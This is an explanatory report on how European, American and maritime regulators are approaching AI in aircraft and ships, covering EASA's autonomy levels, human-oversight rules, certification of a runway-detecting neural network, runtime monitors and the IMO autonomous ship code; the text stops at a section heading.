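As of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a complete set of binding rules written for AI in aircraft. EASA and the FAA decide project by project, and both have started with systems that stop learning before they enter service. EASA has also drafted detailed requirements for human oversight, and in June 2026 it proposed extending its guidance to aircraft with no supervisor on board.

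### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA sorts AI systems by how much of a task a person hands over to them. In September 2026 it listed four levels, from background processing at Level 0 to advanced automation at Level 3. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's newest guidance, explains how the levels divide further. The cockpit examples below are illustrations, not official classifications.

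| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Pilot | Pilot | Nothing to override | AI filters sensor data for another system, and the pilot never deals with it directly |
| 1A: augmentation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot can ignore the information | A weather radar picks out dangerous cloud |
| 1B: decision support | Pilot, with advice | Pilot | Pilot can reject the advice | A program compares airports for a diversion and recommends one |
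| 2A: cooperation | AI, within a task the pilot has set | AI | Pilot, at any moment | A system taxis the aircraft along a route the pilot entered |
| 2B: collaboration | Pilot and AI, towards a shared goal | Either | Pilot, at any moment | A virtual co-pilot takes on part of the work after a failure |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | AI | AI | A remote person, when alerted | An aircraft flies itself while someone on the ground waits for alerts |
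| 3B: unsupervised automation | AI | AI | Nobody | An aircraft flies itself with nobody watching |

Between Levels 1B and 2A, the pilot's role changes from approving to supervising, so from 2A the system carries on if the pilot stops paying attention. The pilot remains mainly responsible up to 2B, and at Level 3 the AI has full authority to decide and act.

Some current cockpit projects are at the lower end of the scale. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, an EASA competition finalist that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would put the system at about 1B. Several pilots in the A350 simulator experiment asked for this kind of help.

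EASA's levels describe how much authority an AI system has. A Level 1 system that gives convincing but wrong advice about fuel could do more harm than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature, so EASA grades the possible harm separately and requires more evidence when it is greater. The levels apply only to AI, so MCAS on the 737 MAX, which was conventional software, would not have had one.

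### Article 14 and the route into aviation law

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article in full. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it requires that the people assigned to oversight can:

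- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item needs adapting for aviation because an aeroplane cannot halt in flight. A stop button is safe only if a pilot or a backup system is ready to take over.

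Article 14 applies to aircraft systems indirectly, through aviation law. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes detailed aviation rules that cover AI safety components. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) described this arrangement while the Act was still a draft, and named airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft as the areas affected. Manufacturers will therefore have to comply with Article 14 in whatever form the aviation rules give it, and EASA has some freedom to adapt provisions such as the stop button.

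Checking compliance will be harder than writing the rule. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with tests of human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the supervisor has been trained. A test measures whether people monitoring the system for a set time notice its errors and override it correctly. Tests give much better evidence but cost more, and their results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

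The 737 MAX would have done well on a checklist of oversight measures, because its pilots had ways to override MCAS and a memorised emergency procedure. Boeing also ran simulator tests, but they left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger. An oversight test for an AI system would need to reproduce the whole situation in the cockpit as well as the system's wrong output.

### What EASA asks of the human role

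EASA developed its expectations in a series of concept papers, so that manufacturers can prepare before formal rules exist. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It divides the human-factors objectives into five groups: operational explainability, human-AI teaming, the interface, error management and failure management.

Operational explainability means giving users understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system reached its result, with detail and timing that suit the task. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer distinguish this from the technical explanations that engineers and certifiers need. A pilot choosing a runway might need to know that the system does not account for the crosswind, but would have no use for a full account of a neural network's calculations. Manufacturers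 must also provide for data recording so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

The teaming objectives matter most at Level 2, where the pilot and the AI divide the work. At 2B they also need a shared understanding of the situation and have to communicate as it changes. The interface objectives cover how they communicate. For example, a spoken message may help a pilot who is watching the runway, but the pilot could miss it among radio calls.

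Error management deals with the person's mistakes, and failure management deals with faults in the system. The ship accidents show why a designer needs both. Manawanui's officers misunderstood equipment that was working, and Royal Majesty's officers missed a fault.

EASA's first proposal for formal requirements, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025 and also covers Levels 1 and 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-regulation site 120magl, summarises its main provisions. The draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn during operation, and AI that mixes several techniques if its effect on safety is high. It also excludes AI tools for verification unless a person independently checks their results.

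An applicant would have to classify each hazard on a five-step scale, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), and estimate its likelihood per hour of operation. The applicant would also have to derive an assurance level, which determines how much evidence to provide. 120magl gives the example of an automated taxiing system, which might rank as H3 and need rigorous testing and fallback procedures. The applicant would also have to document the oversight measures and keep monitoring the risks in service.

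For the person in charge, the draft calls for operational explanations, shared awareness of the situation, flexible division of tasks and management of errors. People can override a Level 2 system because, by definition, they keep control and can step in at any moment. In 120magl's example, an air traffic control assistant would have to explain its proposed solutions and let controllers override them instantly.

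Alerts are especially important at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system or function is designed to work. Outside those conditions, a neural network may produce a confident answer that the pilot has no obvious reason to doubt. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA said the draft addresses uncertain outputs and behaviour outside the intended domain. Explanations and human-centred design should help operators understand the system's limits and intervene safely. Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them.

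EASA wants training to develop expertise at both companies and authorities. Specific changes for pilots will probably come later, because they belong in the licensing and operating rules planned for a second proposal. In the meantime, EASA suggests that authorities ask every applicant how they have handled alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", which would have been hard to show for Boeing's four-second assumption.

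### When the person is remote or absent

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, where the person may be remote or not present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge.

EASA proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In remote oversight, a person away from the aircraft intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

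Remote oversight can work only if the system detects when something is wrong. A remote supervisor who waits for alerts would depend on them as Royal Majesty's officers depended on a position alarm that did not sound, and would have fewer chances to see the surroundings directly. The supervisor would also need a working data link and enough time to understand the situation after an alert arrived.

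Delegated oversight avoids the delay, but is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system while it is in use. A machine that monitors another machine is a useful safeguard, particularly if it has its own sensors and a different design, but calling it human oversight stretches the term. Since aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, EASA may be legally able to accept delegated oversight. It would be clearer, though, to treat such a monitor as a technical protection and state that no human is supervising the flight.

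The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, without counting the accidents it might prevent. Under the proposal, EASA could lower the required assurance by one level if an applicant showed that an AI system made operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would judge each case. Garmin made a similar argument for Autoland, but Autoland replaced a pilot who could no longer fly. The benefit would be much harder to prove for a system in routine use, because the system would be compared with a healthy crew. Applicants could gather some of the evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs under real conditions to collect data.

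### What is binding and what is draft

The documents have very different legal force. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, including Article 108 | Binding law |
| Special conditions for a particular aircraft or system | Binding on that project |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft, consultation closed |
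| Second NPA, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026, apparently not yet published |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, consultation closed, no final version |

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ended in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to the comments, Ryan reported. EASA had planned to publish the second NPA in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. That proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, so the first can have little practical effect without it. The scale of the work may explain the wait, as EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on aircraft design, air operations and pilot licensing. On 5 December, EASA still offered only the proposed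 version of Issue 3.

The EU Council also gave final approval to changes simplifying the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EASA's September paper still gives Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law.

Guidance can become binding on a single project before any general rule exists. EASA has used its concept papers to write special conditions, the same instrument it used for the A321XLR's new fuel tank. Britain, which is outside the EU, has drawn on the same material. UK CAA's special condition *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems, and refers to EASA's framework. A manufacturer can therefore get approval now, but has to negotiate more of the requirements than it would for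 conventional software.

### The American approach

The FAA has gone about this in the opposite order. EASA wrote general guidance first and is turning it into rules, while the FAA uses its existing certification process and works out new methods when a real application needs them. Its roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in 2024, sets out seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise:

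- Work within the existing aviation safety system, and add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short.
- Adopt AI only if it meets strong safety criteria, and preferably if it improves safety or efficiency.
- Do not treat AI as a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and develop it.
- Distinguish "learned" AI from "learning" AI.
- Proceed in steps, starting with narrow functions whose failure would do little harm.
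- Gain experience where the risk is lower, for example with drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights.
- Rely on technical standards agreed with industry.

A learned system's internal numbers stay fixed in service once its training is finished, while a learning system continues to adjust them. Engineers can test a learned system and know that the same program will fly. A learning system might behave differently a month after its tests, and two aircraft of the same type could come to respond differently to the same situation. Pilots who move between them could not reliably predict how each would behave, which would make oversight much harder.

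The FAA's first approvals will concentrate on learned systems, which stay fixed after training. EASA's draft takes the same approach, with training done offline and each update introduced through a controlled and documented change. Even a fixed system can perform worse if its surroundings change, for instance when an airport repaints its runways in an unfamiliar pattern, so it must still be monitored in service.

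An early product of the American approach is an agreement with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on a function that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins used a compact neural network to replace a calculation that needed a lot of computing power. It deliberately chose a function with little effect on safety. The function is at development assurance level D, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect.

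Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions of use, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements, and recorded the method in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle questions about a novel design. The case is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it provides little evidence about oversight, because the pilot decides whether to accept each recommendation and has plenty of time to do so. The method would need considerable additions for a system that acts on the controls.

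### What pilots and manufacturers object to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. It fears that a system at the limits of its domain might invent an answer without telling the crew.

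EASA allows automatic action within limits. It classifies systems by their authority, initially restricts how critical they may be, and bans learning in service. It also requires explanations and monitoring, and says that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. These measures address much of the concern about opaque systems, at least for Level 1.

They do not resolve the objection to shared authority, because a Level 2 system acts automatically by definition. ECA's position is hard to apply literally, since conventional autopilots have long acted within limits that pilots set, and an AI that taxis along a chosen route is not obviously different in kind. The objection is stronger against Level 2B, where it may be unclear who is doing what, and stronger still against Level 3. ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and the proposed reduction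 for a net safety benefit could conflict with that.

AI developers may want recordings of how crews fly. ECA wants to stop manufacturers from exploiting these recordings commercially and employers from using them to punish pilots, and it asks for collective consent and compensation. EASA told Halldale that its draft requires traceable data and puts strong emphasis on ethics where personal data are involved, but did not respond to the demand for compensation. About two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey of aviation professionals also expressed reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

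Manufacturers are more worried about cost and having to satisfy two systems of rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, call EASA's position "pragmatically conservative". Under Issue 2, EASA would not at first accept machine-learned components at levels A or B, the two most demanding. EASA also does not lower a component's assigned level merely because it is a small part of a larger system, and changing the computer that runs the component requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. EASA justifies these limits by citing the lack of operating experience and accepted methods, and expects to revisit them as the methods improve.

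The caution is reasonable while nobody has a long service record, but the difference between the two agencies is harder to defend. A company that wants to sell the same system on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare its evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to harmonise their requirements or, failing that, find a practical way for the two approaches to coexist. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA said that regular leadership reviews would cover the related questions of flight deck automation and certification pathways, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

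## Certifying a neural network that finds the runway

A camera and a neural network could guide an aircraft to a runway that has no radio landing aid, even when GPS is jammed. European and American authorities also used runway detection as their example in working out how to assess a trained network. EASA first studied it with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight-control software, in a project that ended in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes that project and a second one, on a network that spots other aircraft. The FAA then flight-tested Daedalean's runway system, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

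The system's forward-facing camera takes six pictures a second. One network finds runways in each picture. A second takes a small crop around the chosen runway and estimates its geometry, such as the angle between its sides and the point where they would meet in the distance. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from this geometry and the runway's width, which comes from a database, and smooths the result over successive pictures. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The system is at EASA's Level 1 because it only advises the pilot, but it would be at Level 2 or 3 if it were connected to an autopilot.

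### Why the usual software standard does not fit

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace source code back to the requirements it fulfils, so a reviewer can find out why a line of code exists. The American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for machine learning. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) points out that a machine develops the detailed design of a trained network, and that nobody can trace this design directly to what the system is supposed to do.

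Daedalean's second network contains about 2.25 million learned numbers, and the system runs four versions of it side by side. No single number locates the left edge of the runway. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, so engineers can write the usual requirements for it, such as completing a calculation within five milliseconds. But the requirements for the network itself mostly describe the images it must handle, giving ranges for brightness, sharpness and distance, without defining what makes a strip of grey pixels a runway.

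### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. For learning assurance, which also requires evidence about the data and the training, EASA and Daedalean added a second V and called the result a W-shaped process.

The process starts with the operational design domain. Daedalean's system had to provide guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, on an approach angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees. It needed daylight, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and a hard runway with visible markings, so a runway with snow-covered markings would be outside the domain.

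Engineers then collect data to cover that domain. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. People marked the runway in each real image by hand, which took about 20 seconds per image, or more than 1,100 hours in total. The developers inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch, but not correct it. Every file carried a digital fingerprint, so an auditor could trace a trained network back to its images. The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because many images showed the same landing a fraction of a second apart, and the runways at 14 airports are a small sample of the world's runways.

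Before training, engineers choose the measures of success and divide the images into three sets. The network learns from the training set, the engineers compare versions on the validation set, and the developers don't see the test set until the end. In one of Daedalean's training exercises, the first version's errors fell steadily on the training images but rose on the validation images, because the network was memorising what it had seen. The engineers simplified the network, varied the images more and adjusted the training, and on the fourth attempt errors were low on both sets.

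Next, engineers verify generalisation, which means checking that the network performs well on new images from the same domain. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar runways was large in one set of figures that Balduzzi and colleagues give from partway through training:

| Locating the near end of the runway | New images of familiar landings | Runways absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels |
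| Errors within the network's own stated margin (about 68% expected) | 76% | 27% |

The second row is more worrying. The network gives a margin of error with each estimate, and this margin was usually too small on unfamiliar runways, where the estimates were least accurate. The engineers concluded that the network needed more work on these runways. Because the system was still being designed, they also had no separate test set, so even the good figures come from images they had used to compare versions.

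The flight tests, in Florida in March 2021, had mixed results. The system worked well on one runway that was not in its training data. On a parallel runway at the same airport, it failed to lock on in two of four approaches because the other runway came into view first. In those two approaches, it correctly gave no guidance because it detected that its estimates were too uncertain. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

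Verification also covers robustness: small disturbances in the image should not change the network's output much. Daedalean's engineers blurred one small square of the image at a time to see which parts mattered, and found that the network depended mainly on the horizon and the runway's corners and edges. This is reassuring because a network can also score well by relying on an irrelevant feature that happens to appear near runways. The engineers left a full study of robustness for a later certification.

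Engineers then have to move the network from the computers that trained it to the one in the aircraft. The conversion may round its numbers or rearrange its calculations, so they must check its performance again on the final hardware. The flight tests used a commercial graphics processor that was too slow, searching for runways only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system briefly lost the runway in sharp turns. A faster graphics processor would solve that problem but would still be difficult to certify. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) now includes an appendix on the difficulties of making graphics processors comply with guidance for avionics hardware.

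Once the system is in service, the operator has to record missed runways, false detections and times when pilots rejected the guidance. Daedalean's network does not learn in flight, so it will make the same mistake at the same airport until engineers retrain it. The retrained network may fail on some images that the old one got right, so the engineers have to verify it again.

### What the draft standard covers

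SAE International and EUROCAE intend to turn this approach into an industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It had not been published by 5 December 2026. *WG-114*, the responsible EUROCAE working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with the target date moved from June to 31 December 2026. The first American ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

| Covered by the first issue | Left out |
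|---|---|
| Aircraft with or without a crew, and air traffic systems on the ground | |
| Networks trained on labelled examples | Other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning |
| Networks that stay fixed in service | Networks that keep learning |
| Development assurance up to level C | Levels A and B, for the most dangerous failures |
| Development and verification of the learned component | Human factors and information security |

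The ceiling at level C matters most for runway detection. Level C normally corresponds to a major failure condition. A daylight advisory display in a small aeroplane might fit within that limit, if the pilot could reliably notice wrong guidance. A network that steered an airliner's autopilot to touchdown almost certainly would not, because an undetected error could destroy the aircraft. EUROCAE plans separate reports on human factors and security by the end of 2026, and one on reinforcement learning by mid-2027. Until the human-factors work is finished, a manufacturer could follow the whole standard without showing that a pilot can supervise the resulting system.

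### How much failure-free testing is enough?

For the most severe failures, testing cannot replace an argument about what happens inside the network, because showing that such failures are rare enough would take an impractical amount of testing.

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and testers run it for n hours without a failure. The probability of such a run is e^(−λn), which is about 5 per cent when λn equals 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Zero failures in n hours therefore supports a failure rate below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

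Supporting the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an n of about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and any change to the network would restart the count. Supporting the major limit of 10⁻⁵ requires only 300,000 hours, which 100 such aeroplanes could fly in a year. This helps explain why a first standard might stop at level C.

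Adding simulated images does not make the method work. Daedalean made about 100 million training samples by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering its images, but a thousand altered images of one runway provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Conventional software could not pass such a test either, but certifiers accept it because they can also review its design against its requirements. That review provides much weaker evidence for a trained network.

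### Runtime monitors

Since engineers cannot show that the network is reliable enough by itself, they can add a runtime monitor. This separate function checks the system during operation and rejects its output or switches to a backup when the system leaves safe limits. Daedalean designed several checks. One measured whether the image was too dark or blurred, and another compared the answers of the four versions of the network. A third used a rough position from another system, such as GPS, to check that the aircraft was within the approach area. This check would be unreliable during GPS jamming, one of the situations in which the camera would be most useful. The monitoring was unfinished at the time of the Florida flights, so the engineers had switched it off.

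Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check used in GPS receivers. Their network marks the four corners of the runway. The monitor calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then measures the mismatch between the marked corners and where they should appear from there. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No combination of position and orientation fitted all four corners, so the monitor rejected the result. When the researchers introduced the same error into their validation images, the mismatch clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

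The geometry also limits which faults this monitor can detect. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, so only two spare values remain for detecting a fault. If all four corners shift together exactly as they would if the aircraft were somewhere else, the fit is perfect and the monitor accepts a wrong position.

More recently, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues trained a network on *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images generated from four simulator and satellite sources. They broke the network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared at similar rates in images from all four sources, which suggested that they represented the runway itself, while others depended on the style of a particular source.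 A monitor checked each image for 34 of the patterns, mostly of the first kind, and rejected the image if too few were present.

The researchers tested the monitor on images with a runway and on crops from the same scenes with all four runway corners outside the frame. Its AUROC score was 0.96, which means that given one random image of each kind, the monitor would rank them correctly 96 per cent of the time. They did not choose an operating threshold or give separate detection and false-alarm rates.

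As a rough conversion, such a score would mean that a monitor set to wrongly reject 5 per cent of good images would catch about 80 per cent of bad ones, assuming that its outputs for good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width. To catch 99.9 per cent of the bad images, it would have to reject about 73 per cent of the good ones. A monitor that combined several images could do better if its mistakes did not persist from one image to the next. The test was also fairly easy, because an image without a runway is a more obvious fault than a visible runway with its corners in slightly the wrong place.

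### What takes over when the monitor objects

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe fallback when the monitor rejects the network's output. One option is a backup controller, a simpler system that engineers can verify fully. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built something similar for collision avoidance, where a table already gives the correct advice for each situation but is too large for current avionics. They trained a small network to reproduce simplified versions of the table, checked it against every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong. In flight, the system would search the stored list first and use the network only for situations not on it. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries and the list supplied the rest.

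This guarantees agreement with the table at every point the researchers checked, but an aircraft can also be in situations between those points. Runway detection cannot use the same method, because nobody can list every possible camera image with its correct answer.

The backup for a runway network therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a radio landing aid, satellite guidance, a pilot looking out of the window, or a conventional autopilot that abandons the approach and climbs away. One aim of the FAA study was to find out whether a camera could serve when GPS had failed. Satellite guidance would then be unavailable, and a false alarm from the monitor could remove the last working aid.

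### When the network and its monitor fail together

Suppose a network gives dangerously wrong guidance once every 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of these failures. If the misses are independent of the cause of the failure, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. That meets the limit for a hazardous failure condition, but not for a catastrophic one.

But the network and the monitor use the same camera, which low sun may dazzle, and engineers may have trained both on images that lack the same kind of runway. If s is the share of network failures whose cause also defeats the monitor, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁴ × [s + (1 − s) × 10⁻³].

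| Share of failures with a shared cause | Undetected failures per hour | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times worse |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About 100 times worse |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 times worse, as if there were no monitor |

If only 1 per cent of the network's failures share a cause with a failure of the monitor, the system's failure rate is 11 times the limit for hazardous failures. Improving the monitor would barely help, because the rate would still be 10⁻⁶ even if it caught all of the other 99 per cent. A shared source of data also stopped the position alarm on the cruise ship Royal Majesty from sounding.

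Daedalean's four versions of the network have the same structure and differ mainly in the random numbers used to start their training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that engineers must justify any claim that such versions do not fail in the same way. A monitor with its own sensor, such as a radio altimeter, would give better protection.

The figure of one miss in 1,000 also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to see the monitor catch about 3,000 failures in a row. At one failure per 10,000 hours, those would take 30 million hours to occur naturally. Engineers therefore have to create faults, as Valentin and Katz's team did with the 184-metre shift, and then argue that real faults will look similar.

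### What the pilot can check on short final

On short final, the last part of the approach, a pilot in clear daylight is good at spotting large errors. The pilot can see whether the aircraft is heading for a runway or a river, whether the runway is the correct one of two parallel runways, and whether another aircraft is standing on it. Daedalean's display also draws the detected edges over the camera picture, so a badly placed outline is easy to see. During the evening flight in Florida, the FAA's pilots could see a runway the system had failed to detect.

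From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. A pilot would not notice a two-pixel error on a cockpit screen, but Valentin and colleagues (2026) note that an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of the approach.

The outline can fit the runway even when the calculated distance and height are wrong. A narrow runway nearby can look the same to the camera as a wide one farther away, so the system relies on the width in its database. If a 30-metre runway is listed as 27 metres wide, every calculated distance and height will be 10 per cent too small, but the outline will still fit and the approach angle will be correct. In Florida, a smaller error in the listed width made the system underestimate its distance and height. A pilot could catch the error by comparing the calculated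 height with the altimeter, but not by looking at the picture.

The pilot also cannot tell from the display whether the network is processing images like those it was trained on, or whether its stated margin of error is realistic. The engineers and the monitor have to check this before the last few hundred metres of the approach. The 2021 study ended the system's guidance 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, where a small aeroplane is roughly 100 feet up. At 70 knots, the pilot then has about 15 seconds before crossing the start of the runway, which is enough time to abandon the landing but not to work out which instrument is wrong.

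## The IMO code for autonomous ships

IMO's code for autonomous ships deals mostly with what a ship should do when something fails, who should be able to take over, and how a flag administration can check both before approving the ship. It contains little about proving software, whereas work on certifying runway-finding networks concentrates on showing that a trained component is good enough to trust. The code treats conventional software and machine learning alike.

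IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more. IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The code does not cover passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft or pleasure yachts. A flag administration uses the code where it considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient, so a ship with a full crew may need approval under it for a single function, such as navigation. Because the code is not mandatory, almost every provision uses the word "should".

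### One ship, three failures

Under the IMO code, each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own set of limits, called an operational design domain (ODD). The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which includes all those domains and adds limits on area, weather, traffic, data coverage and the division of work between people and machines.

If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. A contingency plan applies to situations that the fallback states do not cover.

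A small coastal cargo ship, for example, might sail with nobody on board. A navigation system would steer it and avoid traffic, and people in a remote operations centre (ROC) would supervise. Its operational envelope could require visibility of at least two nautical miles, no more than eight other ships within six miles, and a working connection to the centre.

First, salt spray obscures the ship's cameras. Every autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), so the camera system reports the fault and the operators receive an alert. The radar still works, and the designers allowed for navigation by radar alone in daylight at reduced speed, so the ship slows down and continues in a degraded state. After dark, the same fault might have put the ship outside its operational envelope.

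When the satellite link fails, a second link over the mobile network takes over, because connectivity should survive any single failure without losing capacity. If that link fails too, nobody can supervise the ship, and it enters its fallback state. In this design, it leaves the shipping lane and circles slowly in a waiting area. IMO asks that the fallback state avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and that it not create an intolerable risk. It does not prescribe the manoeuvre, so another ship might anchor or continue to port.

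The ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the message cannot reach them if the connection is down. The operators then have to infer what the ship is doing from the lack of contact and the plan, much as air traffic controllers do when a drone loses its link.

Finally, the engine stops and the ship begins to drift. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state, and it should be able to drop its anchor autonomously. The anchor may hold in 30 metres of water over sand, but in 300 metres it will not reach the bottom. The ship is then in what IMO calls an unsafe state, outside its envelope with no fallback state to protect it. Under the contingency plan, the company calls the coastguard and a tug, and someone warns nearby ships by radio.

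The sequence is a sound way to plan for failures that happen one after another. But one electrical fault could stop the engine and both links together, and IMO asks for the risk assessment to include foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The code gives the least detail on the last stage. The chapter that defines these states has only one sentence on contingency plans. The chapter on safety management lists subjects for the company to consider, such as help from shore and standby equipment, but sets no minimum requirements, for example for how soon a tug must be able to reach the ship.

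The code's wording is also inconsistent in one place. The chapter on system design says that a system that keeps working "at a reduced performance level" is in a fallback state, but under the definitions the ship would normally be in a degraded state. An operator needs to know which state the ship is in, because only a fallback state means that it has left its envelope.

### What an operator must be able to do

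For each thing an operator should be able to do, IMO gives the designers of the software and the controls a matching duty.

| The person should be able to | The designers should provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the situation | Accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information |
| Verify what the system is doing | Prompt indications of the status of each task, so that the operator can check the system at any time |
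| Intervene in any function | Means to adjust or override the system "in a time frame that minimizes risk" |
| Override the navigation system | A control that is simple, independent of the navigation system and immediate |

The override should be independent because a crashed navigation computer may block any command that passes through it, while a cut-off that bypasses the computer would still work. On a ship with nobody aboard, though, the command has to travel over the data link, so any delay in the link also delays the override, and the override doesn't work when the link is down.

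An immediate override also does not help an operator who has misunderstood the problem. The officers of HMNZS Manawanui could have disengaged the autopilot at any time, but they believed a thruster had failed. IMO partly addresses this by asking that remote operators know which systems they can control and where control currently lies. It does not specifically require a display to make the active mode obvious.

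### Always ready, but how quickly?

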